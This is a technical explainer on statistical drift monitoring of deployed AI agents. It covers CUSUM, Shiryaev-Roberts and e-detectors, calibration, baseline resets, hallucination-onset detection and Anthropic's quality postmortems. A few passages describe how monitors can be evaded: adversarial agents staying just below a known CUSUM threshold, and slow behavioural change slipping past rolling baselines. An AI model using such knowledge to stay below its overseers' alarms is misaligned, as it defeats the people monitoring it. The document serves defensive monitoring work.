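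The next table repeats the calculation for other falls, always with a false alarm about every 61 days. All the CUSUM figures are approximate.

| True pass rate after the change | Five-point daily rule | CUSUM tuned to that rate | CUSUM tuned to 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 20 days | 13 days | 15 days |
| 88% | 8.5 days | 5.7 days | 5.9 days |
| 87% | 4.4 days | 3.3 days | 3.3 days |
| 85% | 1.9 days | 1.6 days | 1.7 days |
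| 80% | 1.0 days | 0.6 days | 0.8 days |

CUSUM's relative advantage grows as the fall shrinks. At 85%, an average day has 30 failures, which is enough to trigger the daily rule, so there is little earlier evidence for CUSUM to add. At 88%, an average day has 24. The daily rule then triggers only on an unusually bad day and ignores earlier days with 26 or 28 failures. In the last row, most of the gain comes from checking after every session instead of at midnight, and an operator whose judge grades sessions overnight would lose that part.

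The gain also grows when the operator wants fewer false alarms. With a limit of 33 failures, the daily rule gives a false alarm about every 11 months and takes 11 days to detect a fall to 87%. A CUSUM with the same average run length takes about five days. As $h$ increases, the delay grows roughly linearly, while the average run length grows exponentially.

Reynolds and Stoumbos reached a similar conclusion about pass/fail data in 1999, using both exact calculations and approximations. A CUSUM on individual items detected changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart on grouped items, and it was also faster than a CUSUM on grouped items.

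Before relying on an approximate $h$, an operator can simulate a few thousand years of normal sessions and count the alarms. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes software for monitoring hospitals, does this for deaths within 30 days of surgery. In its example, the hospital operates on one patient a day and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. Some operators may find this kind of target easier to explain than an average run length.

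The hospital software also gives each patient their own baseline risk, so that a hospital with sicker patients doesn't set off the alarm. The same idea handles weekly cycles. For the agent that normally passes 92% of sessions on weekdays and 85% at weekends, suppose drift multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor on both. A failure then adds about 0.27 on a weekday and 0.25 at a weekend, while a pass subtracts 0.027 on a weekday and 0.050 at a weekend. Because weekend passes subtract more, the higher weekend failure rate no longer builds up as evidence of drift.

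### What "optimal" means

According to Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, Shewhart and Page wanted methods that were easy to use and performed well, and did not set out to prove them optimal. The proofs came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged a detector by its delay in the worst case:

$$\sup_{\kappa}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_\kappa\big[(\tau-\kappa)^+ \mid Z_1,\ldots,Z_{\kappa-1}\big].$$

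The term in brackets is the delay between the change at $\kappa$ and the alarm at $\tau$. The formula averages this delay over what happens after the change, but takes the worst case over when the change occurs and the scores before it. Lorden showed that, among all detectors with the same average run length, CUSUM comes arbitrarily close to the smallest possible worst-case delay as that run length increases. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal even at finite run lengths.

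The worst case matters because good results just before a drop can delay detectors other than CUSUM. Suppose the example agent falls to 86%, and an exponentially weighted average with a weight of 0.25 has its threshold at 88%. Ignoring random variation after the change, the average crosses the threshold on the third day if it started at 90%, but on the fourth if a few lucky days had raised it to 91%. A CUSUM can't fall below zero, however good the earlier results, so the 3.3 days calculated earlier is already its worst-case average delay.

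On ordinary histories, the weighted average and CUSUM are about equally fast. With a false alarm every 250 to 260 days, the weighted average took 7.5 days to catch a 2.1-point fall, and a CUSUM tuned to that fall takes about eight. An operator who already runs a well-chosen weighted average would gain little average speed by switching to CUSUM.

The theorem assumes that the operator knows both distributions exactly, that sessions are independent, and that the change is sudden and permanent. Nie and Yue (2026) point out in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* that the theorem does not apply when the distributions are unknown, because nobody can compute the likelihood ratio.

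The theory also gives a simple formula for the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence per session after the change, and equals $\mu_1$. Halving the size of a fall cuts $D$ to about a quarter.

This formula is inaccurate for the example agent. It gives a delay of ten days for a fall to 87%, three times the delay of the CUSUM above, because a run length of 12,200 sessions is too short for the limit to be accurate when each session provides so little evidence. Xie and colleagues give the logarithm of the desired run length as the asymptotically optimal choice of $h$, which here would be 9.4. With that threshold, the operator would get one false alarm in about four decades and take nine days to notice the fall. Choosing $h$ with the earlier approximation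 and checking it by simulation is much more useful.

### The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic

CUSUM uses the single most plausible start date for the drift. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible start date:

$$T_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\prod_{i=k}^{t} e^{z_i} = (1 + T_{t-1})\,e^{z_t}, \qquad T_0 = 0.$$

For the example agent, each session adds 1 to $T$ and then multiplies the result by 1.3 after a failure or by 0.967 after a pass. Several moderately plausible start dates can together bring $T$ to its threshold, whereas CUSUM uses only the most plausible one. $T$ can't become negative, so it doesn't need a reset at zero.

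Its threshold is easier to interpret. While the agent is normal, the multiplier averages $0.10 \times 1.3 + 0.90 \times 0.967 = 1$, so $T$ grows by an average of exactly 1 per session. A threshold of 12,200 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 12,200 sessions. The actual average is somewhat higher because $T$ overshoots the threshold.

The method comes from work by Albert Shiryaev, who treated the change time as random, with the same small chance of a change at each step. His rule raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened gets high enough. As the assumed chance of a change per step shrinks to zero, the rule becomes Shiryaev-Roberts. An operator who knows roughly how often updates break the agent could use Shiryaev's original rule.

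Which statistic is better depends on how one measures delay. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) lists four formulations of the problem. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) replaced Lorden's worst-case history with an average over histories that had not yet caused an alarm. Under that criterion, a version of Shiryaev-Roberts with a specially chosen random starting value is almost optimal. Wang and Xie also report that the standard version is exactly optimal for a delay averaged over all possible change times. CUSUM is also nearly optimal under Pollak's criterion when false alarms are rare, so for most operators the choice of statistic matters less than the quality of the baseline. CUSUM has the practical advantage of showing when the drift probably began.

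### Where CUSUM fails

With the detector tuned to 87%, $S$ rises on average only while the true pass rate is below 88.6%. If the agent falls only to 89%, $S$ still tends downward, so only random fluctuations can cause an alarm. The delay is finite, though, because these fluctuations eventually take $S$ past any threshold. According to *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on memory in language-model agents, earlier researchers had stated that the delay was infinite, using a proof that swaps an expectation and a minimum. For the example agent, the delay is about 15 days, but it grows quickly with $h$, reaching about 36 days if the operator wants only one false alarm in 11 months.

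A hostile user could exploit this weakness. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) assumes that some agents know the CUSUM threshold and try to stay just below it. In the paper's simulations, which did not use language models, the median time to detect a violation was 71 steps, but a quarter of detections took more than 177.

One remedy is to run several CUSUMs side by side, each tuned to a different size of drop. Another is the generalized likelihood ratio, which searches over both the size of the drop and its start date. This method has to keep past data, which is easy at 200 sessions a day. Both methods need higher thresholds to offset the extra chances of a false alarm.

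Overestimating the baseline causes more false alarms. Suppose the operator measured a baseline of 90%, but the agent's true normal rate is 89%. The detector responds as it would to a drift from 90% to 89%, so it gives a false alarm about every 15 days instead of every 61. The five-point daily rule is affected slightly less, with a false alarm about every 20 days. If the baseline comes from one week of 1,400 sessions, the chance of overestimating the rate by a point or more is about one in nine.

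*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) applies CUSUM to AI models in radio networks. It proves that a false-alarm guarantee still holds if the baseline error is less than half the target shift. The error effectively reduces the target shift by twice its size, so with a three-point target, a one-point error leaves the guarantee of a detector designed for a one-point shift. In one of the paper's runs, the calibration error was larger than the allowance made for it. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) call an exactly known baseline an idealization in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*. Some detectors, including certain e-detectors, do not need a known baseline.

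**Sessions that fail together.** Xie argues that interactions with a language model are rarely independent, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their results back into later requests. CUSUM treats each failure as independent evidence, so one customer's five failed sessions raise $S$ by 1.3, a third of the way to the alarm. If each user has five sessions in a row with a correlation of 0.3, a rough calculation puts the average run length at about ten days instead of 61, compared with about 15 for the daily rule. To restore the 61-day average, the operator would have to raise $h$ to about 7, and detecting a fall to 87% would then take nearly six days.

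Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that computes each likelihood ratio given all earlier data, but it requires a model of how sessions depend on one another. Setting the alarm threshold from real data is simpler. Nie and Yue build artificial histories by resampling blocks of consecutive scores from a normal period, then use these histories to choose the threshold. Resampling in blocks preserves the dependence between neighboring scores.

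The CUSUM optimality theorem doesn't cover slow declines. If the example agent's pass rate falls by 0.2 points a day, a CUSUM tuned to detect a drop to 87% gains no evidence on average for the first week, while the rate is still above 88.6%. Without noise, the alarm would come after about 15 days, when the rate had already fallen to 87%. Noise can trigger it earlier.

A brief fault can end before $S$ reaches the alarm height. For the example agent, 40 sessions at an 80% pass rate would add only about 1.0 to $S$. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) studies this problem in classifiers that retrain themselves, whose error rate jumps after a change in the data and then recovers. According to the paper, an alarm raised after the error rate has returned to normal carries no information about when the change happened. An operator who needs to catch brief outages should therefore run a short-window alarm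 alongside the CUSUM.

### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Xie recommends change-point detection as a central tool for monitoring deployed language models, but reports no experiments. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested the idea within single answers, where each observation is a token instead of a session. The aim was to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a model starts making things up.

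The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Hallucinations appeared in 943 of the answers. The detectors received 33 measurements for every token, such as the probability the model had assigned to it. Itkin set each detector to give a false alarm once per 100 tokens on average.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the start | Share of starts caught |
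|---|---|---|
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network updates an internal state as it reads each token, so its score already accumulates some evidence. Adding an explicit CUSUM made it the fastest detector in the table, but it also caught the fewest hallucinations. The delays in the table exclude missed hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

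Most of the improvement came from a better score for each token. The linear score and the network with CUSUM differed by 19 tokens. Replacing the linear score with decision trees accounted for 12.9 of these, and accumulating evidence accounted for 4.5. The remaining 1.9 were within the noise. A conventional CUSUM that assumed normal distributions for all 33 measurements took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear score without accumulation, because its likelihood ratios were wrong and it mostly accumulated noise.

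The asymptotic formula gives a shortest possible delay of 1.3 tokens, based on an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Itkin treats this delay as an order-of-magnitude figure, and another way of estimating the evidence gives 1.6 tokens. The network's score captured only 0.78 units of evidence per token. Rescaling the network's confidence could not help, because that changes the score and the alarm threshold by the same factor. Extra measurements and a modified training objective also made no difference.

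The false alarm rate in this test was far too high for real use. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one for every answer without a hallucination. Limiting false alarms to 1% of those answers would require a per-token rate about 100 times lower, and the detectors would probably miss even more hallucinations.

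## What if normal behavior is poorly known?

A new agent has too little history to set a CUSUM well. After its first day, the example agent has 200 graded sessions, and its measured pass rate could easily be two points too high. Even a one-point overestimate makes false alarms four times as frequent. An older agent's normal rate can also change for harmless reasons, such as a new customer with harder requests. Some detectors need only an upper limit on the normal failure rate or a small set of normal examples.

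### Betting on failures

A hypothetical gambler suspects that the agent has got worse. Before each session, the gambler receives one new dollar, adds it to the money in hand, and bets part of the total that the session will fail. The odds are fair if the agent fails 10% of the time and unfavorable if it fails less often. The gambler can't expect to profit unless the failure rate rises above 10%, so a large profit is evidence that it has.

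Let $X_t$ be 1 if session $t$ fails and 0 if it passes, and let $r_t = X_t - 0.10$ be the return. The gambler's wealth $M$ starts at zero and follows

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 1/3$, a failure multiplies the money by 1.3 and a pass multiplies it by 0.967. The eight sessions from the CUSUM example give:

| Session | Result | Money before the bet, $1 + M_{t-1}$ | Multiplier | $M_t$ |
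|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 1.00 | 0.967 | 0.97 |
| 2 | fail | 1.97 | 1.3 | 2.56 |
| 3 | pass | 3.56 | 0.967 | 3.44 |
| 4 | pass | 4.44 | 0.967 | 4.29 |
| 5 | fail | 5.29 | 1.3 | 6.88 |
| 6 | pass | 7.88 | 0.967 | 7.61 |
| 7 | fail | 8.61 | 1.3 | 11.20 |
| 8 | pass | 12.20 | 0.967 | 11.79 |

The gambler has received 8 dollars and holds 11.79, far below the 12,200 dollars needed for an alarm. That threshold is set to give an average run length of at least 61 days.

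With these settings, $M$ is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended its guarantee to cases where nobody knows the exact baseline. They call a nonnegative process $M$ an e-detector if, while nothing has changed,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ about when to stop. Since $\tau$ is also the number of dollars received, the inequality means that the gambler cannot expect to hold more than they were given. Now raise an alarm when $M$ first reaches $1/\alpha$. At that moment $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$, so $1/\alpha \le \mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$, and the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$.

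The proof requires only that each session's chance of failing, given all earlier results, be at most 10%. The rate can vary within that limit, for example from 6% one week to 9% the next. Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chance of winning varied with injuries and form. They assumed only that this chance was at most 49% before any improvement. They did not know how large an improvement to expect, so they averaged 69 detectors with different bet sizes. (An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.) With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, when the star player LeBron James was back on the team.

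Sessions that tend to fail together violate the condition. If failures in two sessions by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, a failure in the first raises the chance of failure in the second from 10% to 37%. One remedy is to bet once per user per day on the share of that user's sessions that failed, since the game works for any score between 0 and 1.

The operator still has to choose the limit. Suppose the example agent failed 10% of its first 1,400 sessions. The standard error is 0.8 points, so a limit of 12% leaves a margin of 2.5 standard errors. If the bet is tuned to a rise in the failure rate to 15%, a rough calculation shows that raising the limit from 10% to 12% lengthens the average delay in detecting that rise from just under two days to about four. A rise from 10% to 12% would no longer count as a change.

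In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) present a method that needs no preset limit on the normal pass rate. Applied to pass rates, it accumulates evidence against every possible constant rate and raises an alarm only when the evidence against all of them is strong. If an agent passes 90% of its first 1,000 sessions and 80% of the next 1,000, no single rate fits both halves. The method also reacts to improvements, and it cannot detect a fault that was there from the first session, because a constant 80% looks like normal behavior.

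### What a universal threshold costs

An operator who uses $1/\alpha$ as the threshold doesn't have to simulate anything, but may wait longer for an alarm than necessary. The extra delay depends on how the detector combines its evidence.

For the running total above, the loss is small. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the average run length equals the gambler's average wealth at the alarm. Wealth was below 12,200 one session before the alarm, and a failure multiplies it by at most 1.3. The average run length is therefore between 12,200 and about 15,900 sessions, or 61 to 79 days.

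The same threshold is far too high for CUSUM. A wealth of 12,200 corresponds to the height of 9.4 that gave one false alarm in about four decades. A 61-day run length needed a height of only 3.95, or a wealth of 52. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the total when the operator cannot find a tighter threshold from past data.

A simulation also compared both kinds of threshold when a success rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target run length of 500 observations. A CUSUM that was given the new rate and used a simulated threshold had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A generalized likelihood ratio detector, which also used a simulated threshold but had to estimate the new rate, had a worst average delay of 124. The e-detector used the universal threshold and was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%. Its worst average delay was between 91 and 124 observations, and it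 was sometimes faster than the CUSUM for late changes. Simulating a threshold requires a trustworthy model of normal behavior, which the operator of a new agent does not have.

### Thirty normal examples

A pass rate is a single number, but an operator who wants to know whether an agent's written answers have changed may not know which property to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that selects the property as it runs and uses a calibration set in place of the baseline. The calibration set consists of $m$ examples $Z_1, \ldots, Z_m$ from a period of normal behavior.

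Before each new observation, the detector estimates when a change might have happened and trains a simple classifier to tell the observations before that date from those after it. The classifier's score, $g_t$, should be higher for changed data. The return is the new observation's score minus the average score of the calibration set:

$$r_t = g_t(X_t) - \frac{g_t(Z_1) + \cdots + g_t(Z_m)}{m}.$$

Wealth then follows the same recursion as before. The game stays fair even if the classifier changes at every step, because the gambler commits to it before seeing $X_t$.

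The calibration average is only an estimate of the normal average, so the average run length is guaranteed to be at least $1/\alpha$ only as the number of calibration examples, $m$, grows without limit. The theorem assumes that observations are independent, that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as normal traffic, and that the classifier was not trained on them. The scores must also be bounded and come from a class of classifiers simple enough that calibration averages converge for all of them at once. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an operator cannot use it to work out how many calibration examples are enough.

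Zhou and colleagues simulated 2,000 streams without a change for each of several calibration sizes. With 30 or more calibration examples, the average run length met every target they tried, up to 10,000 observations. With ten, it fell short only at the highest target. When the score was fixed in advance instead of learned, the run lengths were much longer than required.

These results average over many calibration sets, while an operator has only one. Suppose the score is pass or fail. Thirty normal sessions of the example agent should contain three failures, but about 18% of such sets contain one or none. With one failure, the calibration average is 3.3% instead of 10%, and the gambler profits from a normal agent. At an alarm level of 12,200 and $\lambda = 1/3$, the false alarm comes within a day or two. A set with too many failures may postpone false alarms for years, which keeps the average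 time to a false alarm high. Thirty examples worked well in the paper's experiments, whose streams ran for a few hundred observations. For an alarm meant to run for months on a pass rate, a week or more of calibration sessions is safer.

### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

The paper compares four adaptive detectors on three datasets. The first uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image. The second uses a smaller set of features extracted from the embeddings. The third uses yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. The fourth, an ensemble, averages the embedding and question detectors.

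| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rises from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rises from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes | The vendor updates an AI scribe | Ensemble and embeddings |

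The fixed monitors measured either distance from typical calibration examples or movement in a direction that the researchers had described in words beforehand. At the same nominal false alarm rate, the two fastest adaptive detectors beat all of them in every test. On the reviews, the question detector was only slightly slower than a reference monitor that was given the true difference between the two periods. A fixed monitor designed to detect comments about ambiance did poorly because the embedding of a sentence about ambiance didn't match well with how real reviews change. In the test with yellow bills, a fixed monitor built the same way was about as fast as two of the adaptive detectors.

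The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes and clinicians correct them. Each observation was the set of edits between a draft and the signed note. There were 300 notes from the 60 days before a model update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the adaptive detectors were substantially faster than the fixed ones. The questions also helped explain the alarm. For example, in one run the share of notes in which clinicians removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%.

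So the update had improved the scribe, and the clinicians said the same. A detector that looks for any change will also raise alarms for improvements, and someone then has to find out whether the change was good or bad. The hospital's AI team found the questions more useful than the embeddings for telling which it was.

There is less evidence about the question detector's false alarms than about its speed. Zhou and colleagues ran streams without a change only on the reviews and photographs, and only for the detectors that don't use a language model. They argue that the guarantee also holds for the question detector because the language model affects only which features the classifier reads. The model also has to answer the questions consistently over time, so an unannounced update to it could set off the alarm. The detector places no bets during a burn-in period, which was 75 notes for the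 scribe, or 15 days without protection at the department's earlier rate of five notes a day.

### False alarms that come early

An average run length can be long even if many false alarms come at the start. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, describes a rule that tosses a coin at the first step. On heads it raises an alarm immediately, and on tails it waits until step seven. The average run length is four steps, yet half of all runs end in a false alarm at step one.

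*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) constructs a more extreme case. Its rule meets the average-run-length target and has a worst average delay of at most two observations, even though no betting strategy could make wealth grow exponentially after the change. A rule can therefore achieve a good run length and a short delay through the timing of its false alarms.

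E-detectors rule this out. Stop the game at the alarm or after $m$ sessions, whichever comes first. The gambler has received at most $m$ dollars, so their expected wealth is at most $m$. If the alarm level is $A$, an alarm means they hold at least $A$. It follows that

$$P(\text{false alarm within } m \text{ sessions}) \le \frac{m}{A}.$$

Saha and Ramdas prove that the same bound holds for their detector when the baseline is unknown. With $A$ at 12,200, the example agent has at most a 1.6% chance of a false alarm on its first day, 11% in the first week and 49% in the first 30 days. The 30-day limit isn't much higher than the five-point daily rule's chance of nearly 40%.

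An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days can set $A$ to 6,000/0.05, or 120,000. Because wealth grows exponentially after a real change, a threshold ten times higher delays detection of a fall to 87% by only about two and a half days.

An operator can also limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the agent runs. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so an agent that breaks after two years takes longer to catch than one that breaks after two weeks. For Saha and Ramdas's detector, the average delay under this stricter limit is infinite, because the alarm might never come. Most operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm, so the $m/A$ bound over a period they care about would suit them better.

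A higher risk of early false alarms is sometimes worth accepting. Ramdas describes a chart with an average run length of 100 observations that has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation and about 0.9% on each later one. If the score has already shifted by one standard deviation at the start, this chart detects the shift on the first observation 39% of the time, compared with at most 9% for any e-detector with the same guaranteed run length. Its worst-case average delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. This chart could be a good choice on the day after a model update, when a fault is more likely than usual.

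### Frozen and rolling baselines

All of these detectors compare new sessions with a limit or a set of examples, which the operator can freeze or keep updating. With a frozen baseline, every lasting change counts as drift, even a harmless one. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that learned facts from one another, some of which changed over time. With limits frozen after 300 steps, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents kept up with the changing facts. With limits based on the latest 200 steps, the charted score stayed mostly within them.

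A rolling baseline also absorbs real faults. Helm and colleagues prove that once a lasting shift fills the whole baseline window, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. Suppose the example agent's pass rate drops suddenly to 87% and stays there, and the alarm goes off when a day's score is five points below the average of the previous seven days. The expected gap shrinks from 3 points on the first day to 2.6 on the second and 0.4 on the seventh. The rule misses the drop altogether a little over 40% of the time.

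Slow declines are worse. If the pass rate falls by 0.2 points a day, the previous seven days are on average four days old, so their mean is only 0.8 points above today's rate. The gap stays at 0.8 points however long the decline lasts. After 90 days the agent has lost 18 points and passes 72% of sessions, but today's score still looks about a third of a standard error below normal. With a limit of three standard errors, the operator will probably get through all 90 days without an alarm. In general, a trailing window of $w$ days turns a daily decline of $s$ points into a constant gap of

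$$s \times \frac{w+1}{2}.$$

A 28-day window raises the gap to 2.9 points, which is easier to detect but still leaves out most of the loss. Anyone who can change the agent's behavior slowly enough can use the same weakness to avoid triggering an alarm.

CUSUM doesn't solve this problem if its baseline is a rolling window. Helm and colleagues explain that it keeps the evidence it accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but accumulates no more afterwards. Song notes that a detector may miss the change completely if it keeps no earlier evidence.

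Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and catch every slow attack. An operator can still get much of the benefit of both a rolling and a fixed baseline by running two alarms. The first compares each day with the previous four weeks to detect sudden falls. The second compares the seven-day score with a fixed reference from a period that somebody has reviewed and approved.

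| Baseline | Sudden fall to 87% | Fall of 0.2 points a day | Harmless lasting change in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Alarms can continue until someone acts | Seven-day score reaches 88% after about 13 days | Alarms can continue until someone resets it |
| Rolling, seven days | One week to catch it | Gap stays at 0.8 points | Alarms fade within a week |
| Both | Either alarm can catch it | The frozen alarm catches it | A person reviews the frozen alarm and approves a new reference |

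The two alarms need separate thresholds, and the frozen one can open a ticket instead of paging someone. It works best on a probe set, where a change in customers cannot affect the score.

### When to reset

After a planned model update, the old baseline may no longer apply. Xie suggests that when a system enters a new regime, the operator may need to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it. The operator should also reset the accumulated total of a CUSUM or betting detector to zero at the update, because that total is evidence about the previous version.

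The frozen reference should not change automatically when the agent is updated. Suppose each of four updates lowers the example agent's score by 1.5 points. The difference between two weekly scores has a standard error of 1.1 points, so each drop is too small to distinguish reliably from noise. If the operator resets the reference after every update, the agent falls to 84% without an alarm. Before accepting a new reference, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same probe set and compare the new version with both the last approved reference and its immediate predecessor.

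Rebuilding the example agent's baseline takes at least a week of sessions. Until then, the operator can keep the old threshold, or use a fixed lower limit such as 80% if the update was meant to change what the agent does. An alarm during this period is a reason to consider a rollback, and the operator should exclude the sessions that caused it from the new baseline.

The scribe's vendor disclosed little about its update beyond the date, and Zhou and colleagues say that such updates are often unannounced. If an operator traces an alarm to an unannounced update, they should handle the update like a planned one and reset the baseline only after deciding that the new behavior is acceptable. If they reset it just to silence an unexplained alarm, they may be accepting a fault as normal behavior.

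Frequent resets also make the early part of the run length more important. If an operator resets the detector every month, it never runs for longer than a month at a time, so an average run length of several years means little on its own. The $m/A$ bound applies again after each reset, as long as the limit or calibration set is right for the new version.

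## How well does the score track the agent?

Every detector described so far uses the score, which is only an indirect measure of the agent. The score can hold steady while the agent gets worse, or fall when the agent hasn't changed. Anthropic has described two episodes of the first kind in unusual detail.

### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers faults in the servers that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to its coding agent.

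| Began | What went wrong | Who was affected | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Requests went to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 | 30 |
| August 25, 2025 | Stray foreign characters and syntax errors | Some requests to three models | September 2 | 8 |
| August 25–26, 2025 | The most probable token sometimes vanished | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | September 4–12 | 9–18 |
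| March 4, 2026 | Claude Code reasoned less by default | Users who kept the default | April 7 | 34 |
| March 26, 2026 | Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | Sessions left idle for over an hour | April 10 | 15 |
| April 16, 2026 | An instruction to write less hurt coding | Claude Code users on three models | April 20 | 4 |

The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. It affected few requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent far more to those servers, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

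Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The company's tests did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It has since developed tests that distinguish working servers from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

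The 2026 episode began when Anthropic chose to reduce Claude Code's reasoning. Internal tests had shown that this made it slightly less intelligent and much faster, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the drop in intelligence.

The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. A probe set that runs each task straight through could not have exposed this bug, because none of its sessions sit idle.

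The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, the company removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction immediately. If the drop was three percentage points, detecting it in the example agent would take 1,070 sessions, and the agent handles only 800 in four days.

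Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence. More of its staff will use exactly the version customers get.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. InfoQ says the symptoms fit the three causes, though the postmortem does not verify every claim. The pattern of tool use, an indirect score, therefore changed when the company's own evaluations at first did not.

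### How an average hides a fault

If a fault affects a share $f$ of sessions and lowers their pass rate by $d$, the overall pass rate falls by $f \times d$. Suppose a fault like the routing error hit 0.8% of the example agent's sessions and every one of them failed. The score would fall by $0.008 \times 90 = 0.72$ points, from 90% to 89.3%. Detecting that drop takes about 17,700 sessions, or 89 days, by the sample-size formula. If the fault instead lowered the pass rate of those sessions by 30 points, the score would fall by only 0.24 points, and detecting the drop would take more than two years.

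If the pass rate also varies by three points from day to day, detecting a fall of 0.72 points would take nearly six months, even with unlimited traffic. At 16%, the same 30-point fault would lower the score by 4.8 points, which a large service could detect within hours if it graded live traffic.

The average score can also be much the same whether a fault affects many sessions slightly or a few sessions badly. Suppose a session makes 20 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server. About 15% of sessions would be affected, most of them by a single bad answer that the agent might recover from. If follow-up requests stick to the same server, fewer sessions are affected, but those may get bad answers throughout.

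### Splitting the score

The usual remedy is to compute the score separately for each platform, software version or group of users. Suppose a fault is confined to a segment with a share $s$ of the $n$ sessions and lowers the pass rate there by $d$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of one session, the drop in standard errors is

$$\frac{s\,d\,\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} \ \text{ in the overall score,} \qquad \frac{d\,\sqrt{s\,n}}{\sigma} \ \text{ in the segment's own score.}$$

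The second figure is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{s}$. For a segment with a tenth of the traffic, the drop is about three times as clear, even though the segment's score is noisier.

If ten versions of an app each send the example agent 20 sessions a day, and a bug lowers one version's pass rate from 90% to 60%, the overall score falls to 87%. The operator could set an alarm for eight or more failures in any single version in a day.

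| Rule | False alarm per day | Catches the one-version bug | Catches a fall to 87% in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point drop in the overall score | 1.6% | 22% of days | 23% of days |
| Eight failures in any one version | 0.4% | 58% of days | 2% of days |

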